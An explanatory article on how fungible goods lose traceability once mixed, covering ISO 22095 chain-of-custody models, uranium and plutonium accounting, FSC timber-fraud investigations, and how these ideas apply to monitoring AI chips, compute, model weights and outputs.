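# Fungible Goods, Monitoring and the Traceability of Digital Assets

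## Why mixed goods cannot be told apart

A good is fungible if its units can replace one another for the buyer's purpose. A borrower who received one $100 note can repay the loan with another, and a miller who orders a tonne of wheat of a certain grade will accept any tonne of that grade. Markets in money, grain, oil and metals rely on this, since nobody has to examine single units or remember where they came from. But fungibility becomes a problem when a buyer cares about a good's origin. An authorised body can certify where a good came from or how it was produced, for example that timber came from a responsibly managed forest. Once a dealer has mixed certified timber with other timber of the same species and cut, an inspector may be unable to tell the two apart. Researchers who study the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) have raised the same problem about digital goods, which their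 holders can copy exactly and at almost no cost.

### Interchangeable and indistinguishable goods

The Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial laws that American states have enacted in nearly the same words, defines fungible goods broadly. Under the Iowa Legislature's text, goods are fungible if each unit is equivalent to any other like unit by nature or by trade custom, or if the parties to a contract agree to treat the units as equivalent. The goods therefore don't have to be physically identical, and wheat from two farms may count as the same grade even if a laboratory could measure differences. The International Trade Administration's *FTA Provisions for Fungible Goods*, an American guide to free trade agreements, defines them more narrowly and also requires their properties to be essentially identical.

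Two units of a good are interchangeable when buyers will accept either one, and indistinguishable when every test that an inspector can afford to run gives the same result for both. A good may have either property without the other. Banknotes are interchangeable, yet anyone can tell two of them apart by their serial numbers. *Blockchain in Global Supply Chains and Cross Border Trade* (2019), a review of tracing methods, lists halal, kosher and organic foods as indistinguishable from their conventional counterparts, but a customer who keeps halal will not accept the conventional food in place of the halal one.

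Monitoring fails because tests cannot tell mixed goods apart. Interchangeability contributes indirectly, because dealers whose customers accept any unit have little reason to pay for separate storage, so they mix their goods.

Uranium is about as clear a case as exists. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) explains in its 2023–24 annual report that a Japanese utility might buy Australian uranium, have it converted in Canada and enriched in France, and have it made into fuel in Japan. The plants routinely mix material from many countries, and afterwards nobody can separate it by origin. An earlier Australian government report, DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, says there is "no practical way of attaching flags to atoms". Australia therefore attaches its conditions to quantities. If a plant mixes 300 kg of Australian uranium with 700 kg of the same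 quality from elsewhere, 300 kg of the mixture counts as Australian, and so does 30% of whatever comes out of later processing.

Critics object that this gives no assurance that Australian atoms stay out of weapons programmes. DFAT accepts this but denies that it matters. The agreements aim to ensure that Australian exports add nothing to the quantity or quality of military material, and a correct count of kilograms is enough for that.

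The reply works only where the purpose of monitoring is to track an amount rather than a particular unit. *Blockchain in Global Supply Chains and Cross Border Trade* reports that when contaminated food made customers of the restaurant chain Chipotle ill, the company and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could not definitively name the source after months of investigation. Knowing the correct total of lettuce or beef would not have helped them find it.

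Commercial law mostly deals with goods by amount. A warehouse must normally keep each customer's goods separate, but under the New York State Senate's *Goods Must Be Kept Separate; Fungible Goods* it may mix fungible ones, whose owners then own the mass in common and are entitled to shares of it. Similarly, under the New York State Senate's *Commingled Goods*, a lender whose collateral has lost its identity in a mass has a claim on the mass instead of the original goods. These rules work smoothly until the mass is too small to cover every claim. The warehouse statute covers operators who have issued receipts for more than the mass contains, and *Identifying Fungible Goods* (2009), a law review article, addressed who owns which goods at a time when American business bankruptcies had risen 61% in a year.

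Customs officers need a country of origin for each shipment, so lawmakers have settled for a convention. The American rule in eCFR's *Fungible goods* lets traders assign an origin by an inventory method when direct physical identification is not practical. The International Trade Administration gives the example of a Mexican company that buys 3,000 Mexican aircraft clips on January 1 and 1,000 identical Chinese clips on January 3, and stores them together. If it uses first-in, first-out accounting, the first 3,000 clips it ships count as Mexican "regardless of their actual origin". This method gets the total right, but it may mislabel any single clip, and no one will be able to tell.

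### Why inspection leaves the odds unchanged

A test is informative only if certified and uncertified units tend to give different results. Suppose that a buyer is 70% sure that a load is certified, which is to say that the odds are 7 to 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds after a test:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this result if certified ÷ chance of this result if uncertified)

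A buyer who is 70% sure that a load is certified has odds of 7 to 3. If 90% of certified loads and 30% of uncertified loads pass a test, a pass multiplies those odds by 3, to 7 to 1, and the buyer is now 87.5% sure. If both kinds pass equally often, whether at 99% or 5%, the result multiplies the odds by 1 and the buyer is still 70% sure. Repeating the test does not help, because each repetition multiplies the odds by 1 again. A more precise instrument does not help either if it measures a trait that both kinds share.

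Evidence from outside the good can still change the odds. Suppose a buyer is 70% confident and sees an invoice that every certified seller can show. If one uncertified seller in ten manages to forge it, the invoice multiplies the odds by 10 and raises the buyer's confidence to about 96%. If nine in ten can forge it, confidence rises only to about 72%. How useful a document is as evidence therefore depends on how many people have faked it, which in turn depends on how much a fake earns.

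Wood with the label of the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which certifies forests and traders, can sell for more because customers trust the label. A seller who uses the label falsely can collect this premium without the extra cost of producing certified wood. Suppose buyers would pay $10 extra per unit for wood they knew to be certified, and producing it costs $6 extra. If buyers know that 70% of the labelled wood is genuine but cannot tell which, they will pay about $7 extra. The honest producer keeps $1 of that, while the false claimant keeps all $7. If this profit attracts more false claimants until only half the labelled wood is genuine, buyers will pay $5 extra. The honest producer then loses $1 per unit and has reason to stop, while the false claimant still makes $5.

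Inspecting the goods cannot break this cycle, so something else has to deter false claims, such as an audit of the books with a penalty large enough to outweigh the premium. How many sellers act on the incentive to cheat is an empirical question, although *Blockchain in Global Supply Chains and Cross Border Trade* describes fair-trade, organic and non-GMO certifications as easy to fake.

### From timber to AI

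Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, which proposes an international body that would certify states, backed by trade restrictions. They compare the kinds of monitoring used in other industries, including chain-of-custody auditing, which checks the record of who held a good, and what they did to it, from origin to sale. They consider it particularly useful for fungible products, where telling certified from uncertified units is difficult or impossible. They add, in a single sentence, that digital assets can have this property, "but preventive measures are available".

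The only support for the last clause is a footnote in which Trager and colleagues mention techniques for marking the ownership of digital assets and guaranteeing that nobody has tampered with them, and new standards for recording their custody. Their example is C2PA, an industry standard for the origin of media files. This is thin support, because a stolen copy can pass both an ownership check and a tamper check. It still bears the owner's mark, and the thief has had no need to alter it.

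The phrase "digital assets" also covers things that behave very differently. Four matter most in AI:

- AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. They are physical objects, but they are what makes the digital goods possible.
- Compute is computing work, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example, that states license the development of models that take more than 10^24 FLOP.
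- Model weights are the file of learned numbers that makes a trained model what it is. Whoever has the file and suitable hardware can run the model.
- Outputs are the text, images, sound, video and computer code that a model produces.

| Asset | Can a unit be in two places at once? | Does it carry an identity? | Does the identity survive alteration? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip | No | Yes, if the maker gives it a serial number or a built-in code | A label comes off easily; a code inside the chip is harder to remove |
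| Compute | No; each operation happens once, on one chip | No; only a log can connect it to a user or purpose | There is nothing left to alter except the log |
| Model weights | Yes, in any number of exact copies | The content has one, but all exact copies share it | An exact code fails after the smallest change, while the model's abilities may hardly change |
| Outputs | Yes, in any number of exact copies | Usually only if someone adds a mark or record | Depends on the mark; rewording or cropping can destroy it and leave the content usable |

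Chips are the easiest of the four to tell apart. Two chips of the same model are interchangeable to a customer but can still have different serial numbers, as banknotes do. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring an ownership registry built on unique hardware IDs. Compute is more like uranium. A multiplication is the same operation whether it helps forecast the weather or train a language model, and it is over once the chip has performed it, so an inspector who arrives later can only examine records.

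Unlike physical commodities, weights and outputs are not conserved in quantity, which makes them harder to monitor. Uranium accountants can detect a loss by comparing the books with what is in the store. In 2023–24, for example, ASNO recorded a difference of 32.93 kg of depleted uranium at one site, in shielding pots that could not be located. But someone who copies a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the owner's stocktake will show nothing missing.

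### Hashes and digital signatures

Most schemes for identifying a file use two tools, one of which is the hash, a short code calculated from the file. The same file always gives the same code, and changing even a single bit gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share a code, so a regulator who has recorded the hash of an approved model can later check in minutes whether a company is running exactly that file.

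A digital signature links a file to a person or organisation. The signer's software calculates the file's hash and combines it with a secret key, a long number that only the signer holds. Anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the holder of the secret key approved this file. It does not prove that the file's contents are true, or that this copy reached its present owner lawfully.

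Signature and hash checks give strong evidence when they succeed and much weaker evidence when they fail. If forging a signature is practically impossible, a valid one shows that the file was approved, but a missing one may mean only that someone saved the file in another format. Suppose half of all certified files lose their signatures in ordinary handling, while uncertified files never had any. A missing signature then halves the odds that a file is certified, so the buyer who began 70% sure is still about 54% sure. A hash that doesn't match is also ambiguous, since the file may be unrelated or may be the approved model with one number changed.

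### Preventing the loss of identity and detecting it afterwards

A preventive measure is a mark, record or restriction that is in place before the good is mixed, copied or passed on. Detection comes later and relies on whatever traces remain, such as a shortage in the accounts or a measurable trait that connects a model to its source. The order matters because many marks cannot be added later. Marking an original file, for example, does not mark the copies already in circulation.

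The measures in Trager and colleagues' footnote keep an identity attached to a file but do not stop anyone from copying it. To prevent copying, a developer has to restrict access, and elsewhere in their report Trager and colleagues want regulators to require security against unauthorised copying of weights. They also believe that determined states, and perhaps others, can steal AI systems, and they note that many more people can run an advanced model than could build one. A single lapse can therefore undo the restriction permanently, whereas a lumber yard that mixes one delivery spoils only that delivery.

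Even a mark or record made in time is useful only if it is reliably linked to the item it describes. The European Union, as quoted in *ChainGuards* (2026), defines traceability for food as the ability to follow a product "through all stages of production, processing and distribution". In practice, people usually follow the record instead. *SoK* (2024), a survey of methods against counterfeiting, distinguishes the physical product from its digital records and argues that authenticity depends on a trusted link between them, for example through the unique surface of a piece of paper. Files are easier to link to their records because anyone can calculate a file's hash from the file itself, with no tag that could fall off or move to another item. But the hash identifies only the file and doesn't show whether statements about it are true. *ChainGuards* notes that tracing systems built on blockchains,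 which are shared ledgers designed to resist later changes, typically assume that the sensor data they receive are reliable or that someone else has checked them. A false entry in such a ledger is as permanent as a true one, and if a developer signs a false statement about how it trained a model, the signature is still valid.

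## How records take the place of inspection

Auditors who cannot tell certified goods from others by testing them can still check what each firm bought, processed and sold. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, sets out the most general rules for doing so in *Chain of custody* (2020), cited in the trade as ISO 22095. Certification schemes for food, timber, fish and minerals had been using the same few methods under different names, and ISO gave each method one name and one definition. In January 2026 it added Part 2 of *Chain of custody*, on mass balance, and Part 3, on book and claim.

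The ISO standard covers "specified characteristics", the properties that a chain of custody is supposed to preserve. Some show up in the product, such as the chemical treatment of wood at a pulp mill. Others, such as the absence of child labour, normally leave no trace in it, so an auditor has to rely on the record alone.

### The five models of ISO 22095

ISO ranks its five models by how far they ensure that certified material is physically present in what the buyer receives. The table starts with the strictest.

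| Model | What a firm may mix | What the buyer may claim | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Nothing from any other source | The product comes from one named source | Separate storage and clear labels at every stage; amounts in and out |
| Segregated | Certified goods from different sources | The product is certified, without naming a single source | Separation from all uncertified goods; amounts in and out |
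| Controlled blending | Certified and uncertified goods, in a known proportion | Every unit contains the stated percentage | Separation up to the point of mixing; the proportions in each batch |
| Mass balance | Certified and uncertified goods, in varying proportions | The purchase supports certified production, or the product is partly certified on average | Certified sales against certified purchases over a set period |
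| Book and claim | Anything, since certificates and goods travel separately | Someone has produced an equal amount of certified goods | The issue, ownership and cancellation of certificates |

The identity preserved model is the only one that always lets a buyer trace a particular item to its source. ISO's example is lamb that every firm in the chain keeps apart from other meat, so the shop can name the farm. A clothing maker that buys recycled fibre from several suppliers needs only segregation, because its customers care whether the fibre is recycled, not who supplied it.

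Controlled blending suits anything a firm makes to a recipe. ISO describes a juice maker that keeps Dutch apples and pears apart until it mixes them, after which every container holds equal parts of each. It also applies the model to steel reinforcing bars, which a mill makes by melting scrap and adding measured amounts of alloy. The scrap can no longer be identified after melting, but the mill rolls ribs into the new bar in a pattern that shows its country and producer.

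Under mass balance and book and claim, the buyer may receive nothing that came from a certified source. Whether this matters depends on what the buyer expects. ISO calls an expectation item-based if the buyer wants a characteristic in the item itself, as a customer who keeps halal does, and market-based if the buyer only wants the market as a whole to deliver it. Someone who buys a certified table to support good forestry may not mind which forest the wood came from. ISO says labels must make the difference clear, and for palm oil under mass balance it gives the wording "This product contributes to the production of certified sustainable palm oil".

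A firm may use the same model as its supplier or a weaker one, but not a stronger one. If a refinery mixes segregated palm oil with ordinary oil under mass balance, no firm further down the chain can make it segregated again. BSI (2020), the British national standards body, explains that a firm can describe a whole supply chain only by its weakest model.

ISO requires an audit at least once a year and lets firms that cannot visit every site choose which to visit on the basis of risk. The auditor may be the firm itself, a customer or an independent body, as long as the firm discloses which. Two firms can therefore follow the same model but face very different scrutiny. ISO also warns that a chain of custody alone does not support any claim about a product. Somebody must establish a characteristic such as good forest management at the source, and the records can only preserve it.

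### The mass-balance calculation

Suppose that a sawmill buys 100 tonnes of certified logs and 300 tonnes of uncertified logs, saws them together and turns half the weight into boards. It now has 200 tonnes of boards. ISO's formula gives the amount that the mill may still sell as certified, which ISO calls the credit balance:

credit balance = previous balance + (certified purchases × conversion factor) − certified sales

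The conversion factor is the share of the input that ends up as product, here 0.5. A mill that starts with no credits and buys 100 tonnes of certified input may sell 100 × 0.5 = 50 tonnes as certified. If it sells 80 tonnes as certified, its balance is 0 + 50 − 80 = −30, and an auditor with the purchase and sales invoices can see that it has sold 30 tonnes too many. Nobody can tell which 30 tonnes were the excess or which customers received them, but the auditor can hold the mill responsible without knowing this.

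A mill that wants to hide the excess can overstate its conversion factor. ISO lets each firm determine its own factor, provided it is accurate and justifiable. With a factor of 0.8, the 100 tonnes of certified logs would have yielded 80 tonnes of boards, and the balance would be zero. But at that factor, all 400 tonnes of logs should have yielded 320 tonnes of boards, and the mill made only 200. An auditor can detect the overstatement by comparing total purchases with total production, which is one reason to require records of the uncertified wood as well.

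The mill can pass its 50 certified tonnes on to customers in two ways, both of which give the same certified total. Under the credit method, it sells 50 tonnes of boards with a full claim and 150 tonnes with none. Under the rolling-average method, it sells all 200 tonnes with the claim that 25% of the wood is certified on average, because a quarter of the logs were certified.

The scheme sets the period over which the average is calculated. Suppose the mill bought 200 tonnes of logs in January, half of them certified, and 200 tonnes in February, none certified. If the period covers both months, boards made in February carry the same 25% claim as boards made in January, even if the mill had already used all the January logs.

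The two methods also differ in what happens to an unused amount. Under the credit method, a mill that has sold only 30 of its 50 tonnes can carry the other 20 into the next period if the credits have not expired. ISO does not allow this under the rolling-average method, which requires the mill to assign the whole amount to products before the period ends. Under either method, if auditors look at the balance only at the end, a long period gives the mill time to sell certified boards first and look for certified logs afterwards. ISO recommends keeping balancing periods as short as possible.

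A more contentious choice is which products get the credits. Say 100 tonnes of the mill's boards go to furniture makers, who pay extra for certified wood, and 100 tonnes go into pallets, for which nobody pays extra. Proportional attribution would give 25 tonnes of credits to each, while non-proportional attribution lets the mill assign all 50 to the furniture boards. ISO defines both methods and leaves the choice to the body that writes the scheme's rules.

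The argument for letting the mill choose is that the total stays correct and the extra income may pay for more certified logs. But the same label can then mean different things on two products, and ISO concedes that firms' different ways of applying mass balance may cause confusion and make the method less credible.

### Certificates that travel without the goods

Under certain conditions, a firm may move credits between two of its own sites without moving any wood. Mass balance still requires the paperwork to accompany a delivery between different firms. Book and claim removes this requirement, so a firm can buy the certificate from one seller and the goods from another.

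Renewable electricity is the usual example. A wind farm feeds power into a grid that also carries power from gas plants, and every socket delivers the same mixture regardless of the customer's contract. A recordkeeper, the organisation that runs the register, issues certificates to the wind farm for the power it produces. An electricity supplier buys these certificates and retires them, or permanently cancels them, when it tells a customer that the power is renewable. To verify the claim, an auditor compares the certificates with the wind farm's meter readings and checks that nobody has used one twice.

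Customers who buy no certificates can still cause double counting. Suppose that a grid carries 40 units of renewable power and 60 units of fossil power, and that some customers buy certificates for all 40 renewable units. The other customers use the remaining 60 units. If they claim that 40% of their power is renewable because 40% of the grid's power is, they claim 24 units, and the total claimed rises to 64 units when only 40 were produced. They should instead use what ISO calls the residual mix, which is the power left after subtracting everything that certificates cover, and which in this case contains no renewable power.

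A scheme may have several recordkeepers, but they need a way to stop the same certificate from circulating in two registers at once. ISO also rules out book and claim for food and medicine safety, where a correct total does not help, as in the Chipotle outbreak.

### False certificates and reconciliation between firms

The sawmill's calculation assumes that its suppliers' certificates are accurate. Suppose the mill now sells exactly 50 tonnes of boards as certified. Its balance is 0 + 100 × 0.5 − 50 = 0, and its auditor finds nothing wrong. But the logging company that sold it the 100 tonnes of logs had cut only 60 tonnes in certified forest, and had made up the difference with other logs and false certificates. The mill's books don't show this, so the mill has in good faith sold 50 tonnes of boards as certified when it had bought only enough certified logs to make 30 tonnes.

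The logging company's own auditor may find nothing either. The company can keep one invoice listing 60 tonnes of certified and 40 tonnes of ordinary logs, and send the mill another listing 100 tonnes of certified logs. Its books then show 60 certified tonnes in and 60 out. The mill's books show 100 tonnes of certified logs in and 50 tonnes of certified boards out. Each set of books balances, and only someone who sees both can notice that the company reported selling 60 certified tonnes while the mill reported buying 100. Reconciliation between firms means comparing both firms' records of every sale.

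ISO uses "reconcile" more narrowly, to mean comparing one firm's own purchases with its own sales. Under the 2026 rules, each organisation keeps its own mass balance and stops counting goods once they leave for the next firm. ISO does require firms to confirm that their inputs have the characteristics suppliers claim, and to assess suppliers at least once a year. These checks can expose a careless supplier, but a dishonest one can show the mill's assessor false books that match the mill's invoice.

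Reconciliation can also miss fraud. If the mill takes part, both firms report 100 tonnes and their figures agree. The discrepancy then moves one step up the chain, where the logging company has sold 100 certified tonnes but obtained only 60. The company can hide this by bribing a certified forest owner to report a sale of the missing 40. The records then agree all the way back to the forest, so the certifier has to check physically whether the land could have produced the reported harvest.

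Mismatches can have innocent causes, since logs lose weight as they dry and two firms may close their accounts on different dates. Investigators have to follow up each discrepancy, and they need data from every firm in the chain, including firms that would rather not reveal whom they trade with. Still, fraud with false timber certificates is a known problem, and comparing invoices costs little compared with a laboratory test, which could not settle the matter.

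### Material unaccounted for

Timber auditors look for more certified goods than the purchases can explain, whereas nuclear inspectors look for less material than a plant should hold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not secretly take plutonium or uranium from civilian plants to make weapons. The document that sets out its inspection agreements gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

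The IAEA defines a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of that much weapon-usable material within one month if it is not mixed with the intensely radioactive waste in spent fuel. These figures come from *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005), a critical review of how well inspectors can meet such goals.

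Inspectors can count fuel rods, but a reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel to recover the plutonium, and nobody can count a liquid. The operator has to measure what comes in, what goes out and what is in the tanks, and then calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 560 kg left at the end, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg. This is five significant quantities, but there may be no plutonium missing, because the measurements are uncertain by more than 40 kg.

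Lyman puts the typical measurement error at reprocessing plants at about 1% of throughput. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, the standard deviation of the MUF (the usual size of its random error) is then 80 kg. If the errors are normally distributed, inspectors who want false alarms in no more than 5% of years when no material is diverted must ignore any shortfall below 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.

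A thief who takes exactly 132 kg has an even chance of escaping, since measurement errors are as likely to lower the apparent loss as to raise it. For inspectors to catch 95% of thefts, the amount taken must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations:

smallest loss that inspectors reliably detect = 2 × 1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

This is about 33 significant quantities. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same calculation in 1990 for the large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan. According to Lyman, he arrived at 246 kg, which corresponds to a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

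If the thief takes only 8 kg, the plant's books will trigger an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nobody has taken anything. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds that someone has taken 8 kg by about 1.2. For a loss of this size, the books are almost as uninformative as a test that certified and uncertified goods pass equally often.

Lyman argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as travellers have accepted stricter airport checks since the attacks of September 11, 2001. This would help them catch large thefts but would do little about small ones. With a measurement error of 80 kg, or 1%, inspectors who wanted to catch 95% of 8 kg thefts would raise false alarms in about 94% of years without a theft. To catch the same share with false alarms in only 5% of those years, they would need to cut the error to about 0.03%. Accounting for the compute of a large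 data centre would pose the same problem, because a small percentage of the total can be a large amount of computation.

More frequent stocktaking is another remedy. A twelfth of 8,000 kg is 667 kg, so with monthly accounts the error falls to 6.7 kg and the smallest reliably detected loss to about 22 kg, leaving aside errors in measuring the stock itself. But a thief could still escape detection by taking 1 kg a month. CNIC's *Data*, a review of Japan's plutonium accounts for 2004 by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, similarly points out that a shortfall may stay below a significant quantity every year and still exceed it over several years. Inspectors can add the monthly figures together to look for a slow theft, but the errors then accumulate too.

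The IAEA once used a looser target based on what its instruments could detect, but it had dropped that target from its criteria by 1991. Some people saw this as a tightening of standards. Lyman suspects it also served to conceal how poorly the accounts performed.

His examples show how long a shortfall can remain unexplained. At a Japanese plant that made reactor fuel from plutonium, powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. Measurements of the powder in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. Even if all 69 kg was still inside the equipment, the IAEA could not rule out from these measurements that 8 kg was missing. The operator refused to cut the equipment open until an American campaign group made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing the equipment, and announced in November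 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

### Comparing figures, seals and cameras

An operator who steals plutonium can also falsify the plant's data, so inspectors take their own measurements and compare what one site says it shipped with what the next site says it received. The nuclear industry calls the gap between these two figures the shipper-receiver difference. The same comparison would expose the logging company.

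In January 2003, Japan admitted that this difference had reached 206 kg at its Tokai reprocessing plant, which had been running since 1977. Some months later it attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal casings of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman questions how anyone could know these amounts so precisely. The amount shipped was never measured directly, so the episode also shows that reconciliation is weaker when one of the two figures is an estimate.

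A leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, is evidence both for and against these comparisons. A broken pipe spilled dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 significant quantities. The accounting staff gave the first warning when they noticed an odd shipper-receiver difference in March 2005, while several of the safety instruments were not working properly. But the leak had been going on for eight months by then, and the staff needed another month to establish what had happened, which was far too slow for a goal of detection within one month.

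Seals and cameras provide evidence without weighing anything. Once inspectors have measured a container's contents and sealed it, an intact seal on their next visit is good evidence that nobody has opened it, so they can reuse the old figure without adding a new error. A camera at a storage pond can show whether anyone moved a fuel cask, but not how much plutonium was inside. In the terms of ISO 22095, these devices keep part of the stock segregated, so inspectors need the balance only for the rest.

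Seals and cameras work less well where the material is in constant use. Inspectors cannot seal a tank that the plant pumps liquid through all day, and a camera covers only the routes that somebody thought to watch. The Japanese government has cited seals and surveillance to defend its accounts. CNIC replies that material balances remain the core of the IAEA's system, and that the shortfalls would probably grow once Rokkasho was separating tonnes of plutonium a year. Tokai separated only 259 kg in 2004.

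### National obligations on interchangeable uranium

The IAEA's accounts record how much nuclear material a state has. Supplier countries also want to know how much of it falls under the conditions they set when they sold it, such as a ban on military use. Australia's rule of counting kilograms instead of atoms is mass balance with a government acting as the certifier. The supplier country can reconcile its own export figures with the balance its customer reports.

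Several countries can have a claim on the same mixture. Suppose 1,000 kg of uranium includes 300 kg from Australia and 200 kg from Canada, which has a similar rule. An enrichment plant turns the mixture into 100 kg of enriched and 900 kg of depleted uranium. Australian obligations then apply to 30 kg of the enriched uranium and 270 kg of the depleted uranium, and Canadian obligations apply to 20 kg and 180 kg.

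The shares have to be proportional for the obligations to have any force. If the plant could assign them freely, as a sawmill can under non-proportional attribution, it could put all 300 kg of Australian obligations on the depleted uranium, which is of little use for fuel or bombs. The total would still be correct, but Australia would have no say over any of the enriched uranium.

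## What audits of timber, fish and biofuel have found

Australia can check its uranium accounts because its customers report how much they hold. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), the largest certifier of wood products, lacks such figures because firms trade certified wood without telling it the volumes, the environmental news site Mongabay reported in October 2025. FSC therefore cannot compare how much certified wood leaves forests each year with how much reaches shops. It has compared firms' records only in selected trades, and the results show in some detail how firms cheat.

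### How FSC compares firms' records

Independent certification bodies audit FSC's traders, normally once a year. FSC told Mongabay that the auditors review each trader's invoices. But Phil Guillery, who oversaw the integrity of FSC's system from 2011 to 2021, said in an interview with Holst (*Former FSC Integrity Director*) that auditors would check only whether a supplier held a certificate, not whether the volumes matched.

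FSC calls its own comparison of trading partners' records a transaction verification loop. FSC's *Supply Chain Integrity* divides the work into three phases:

1. Every certificate holder in a chosen trade submits its purchases and sales for a set period. The data usually include the trading partner, quantity, species and type of claim, but no prices. Assurance Services International (ASI), FSC's partner for monitoring supply chains, looks for volumes that don't match.
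2. ASI asks for documents that might explain the mismatches, such as invoices and shipping papers.
3. ASI recommends which firms to block. A blocked firm loses the right to sell anything as FSC-certified.

A firm that refuses to hand over its data can lose its certificate.

FSC calls it a "false claim" when a firm sells ineligible wood as certified, whether or not the firm meant to. If the wood is eligible but carries the wrong FSC label, the claim is "inaccurate". FSC calls a false claim fraud only when someone can prove beyond doubt that it was intentional, so its count of frauds will always be lower than the number of false claims.

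Peter Feilberg, who runs the sustainability nonprofit Preferred by Nature, told Mongabay that these investigations rely on paper records, can take one to two years and reach only a tiny share of FSC's volume. By the time they finish, customers have long since bought the falsely labelled goods. According to FSC, ASI launched its investigation of birch plywood in September 2023, and FSC published the final results just over two years later, in October 2025.

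### Pellets, bamboo and birch

FSC and ASI began examining wood pellets in March 2021, after allegations that uncertified factories were making pellets from illegitimately harvested wood and selling them as certified. According to Timberbiz, a trade news site, ASI collected the 2020 transactions of 139 certificate holders in Asia. Vietnam was the main exporter and Japan the biggest importer. The export and import volumes did not match, and ASI found potential false claims.

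In October 2022, FSC blocked An Viet Phat Energy, a Vietnamese company, for false claims on large volumes of wood pellets. *Fraud at FSC Briefing* (2025), by the British investigative nonprofit Earthsight, cites a 2018 list that ranked the company fifth among the world's pellet producers. One producer of that size can sell more falsely labelled material than dozens of small workshops, so the number of blocked firms is a poor measure of the volume affected.

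The third investigation of bamboo showed how firms avoid their auditors. Timberbiz's *FSC investigates bamboo supply chains* describes five certificate holders that FSC blocked. One of them, Xuancheng Bothbest, repeatedly obtained a certificate between 2018 and 2022 and gave it up within 12 months, before its first annual audit was due. Hangzhou Zen Bamboo reported no certified sales for three years while selling bamboo plywood as fully certified. After it lost its certificate, a successor company obtained a new one.

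ASI found many of the hidden sales in records that the sellers' customers submitted, or in figures that the sellers gave ASI but had kept from their auditors. In the birch plywood trade, the Turkish manufacturer Petek told its certification body that it had sold no certified products from 2021 to 2023, but three customers reported buying certified plywood from it. FSC's *Final results of the birch plywood supply chain investigation* (2025) also describes a Chinese firm that sold two customers more certified wood than it had in stock.

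FSC blocked four firms when it published those results, and had blocked a total of eight by the time it reported in 2026 on a second birch investigation, into wood panels. In the second investigation, ASI examined the 2023 transactions of 665 certificate holders. The main concern was Russian wood, which has not been FSC-certified since FSC withdrew from Russia in April 2022. Neither investigation found evidence that certificate holders had bought from formerly certified Russian companies after that date.

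This does not prove that no Russian wood got in. Some firms gave up their certificates after the investigation began, possibly to avoid submitting data, and others falsified documents. A Russian sawmill could also sell through a foreign dealer who supplied false papers, and the certificate holder's books would then contain no Russian purchase. However, many mismatches had innocent explanations, such as employees' mistakes or the practice at some Eastern European firms of recording birch simply as "hardwood".

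FSC's list of investigations includes one into African teak that ended in January 2025 and detected no false claims. Sam Lawson, the director of Earthsight, claims that people who look for FSC fraud "nearly always find it", in a press release that Forest Machine Magazine published as *Fraud threatens collapse of world’s biggest wood sustainability watchdog*. But FSC mostly investigates where it already suspects false claims, so we can't use the blocked pellet producers or the teak result to estimate what share of all FSC wood is falsely labelled.

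### How much certified wood is falsely labelled?

Guillery told Holst that he had estimated 20–30% of claims in the FSC system to be false, and that he had seen no sign since then that the share had fallen. He gave no data or method. His estimate rests on ten years in a job where he saw more of the problem than most people do, but mainly the worst cases. For example, he said that nearly all snowboards in Europe and the United States carried an FSC label for several years, and that his team investigated and found almost all of those claims to be false.

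FSC (2025) replied two days after the interview that the estimate was outdated and that nobody had provided verified evidence for it. It had already tightened its rules for paulownia, the light wood used in the snowboards. Since 2021, firms have had to trace paulownia back to a certified forest before selling it as certified, and an investigation in 2022 found only one company making false claims. This is decent evidence that stricter rules can reduce false claims in a small trade, but we can learn little from it about other trades.

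According to Holst in *FSC defends integrity measures as critics push for reform*, Feilberg defended Guillery as probably the most credible expert on the subject. A senior FSC official who spoke to Mongabay anonymously thought the true share was probably above 30%. Both opinions are informed, but neither man supported his with a sample of claims. FSC has not published a competing estimate, and without central records of volume it would struggle to produce one.

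In October 2025, Earthsight estimated the fraud at $10–30 billion a year. It did not explain the calculation in its press release, but its references list a 2008 FSC presentation on markets immediately before Guillery's interview, which suggests that it multiplied his percentages by total sales. If so, it assumed total sales of between $50 billion ($10 billion ÷ 0.2) and $100 billion ($30 billion ÷ 0.3) a year, and its dollar figure would not be independent evidence for Guillery's estimate.

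Another problem with such a multiplication is that Guillery estimated the share of claims that are false, not the share of sales, so a claim on one crate of snowboards counts as much as a claim on a shipload of pellets. If false claims are concentrated in small shipments, they may make up 25% of claims but only 10% of sales. It is just as possible that they are concentrated in large shipments and make up a larger share of sales than of claims. Earthsight also cites three cases that it values at $100 million, $50 million and $100 million. Mongabay could not verify these figures, which add up to only 2.5% of the lower estimate.

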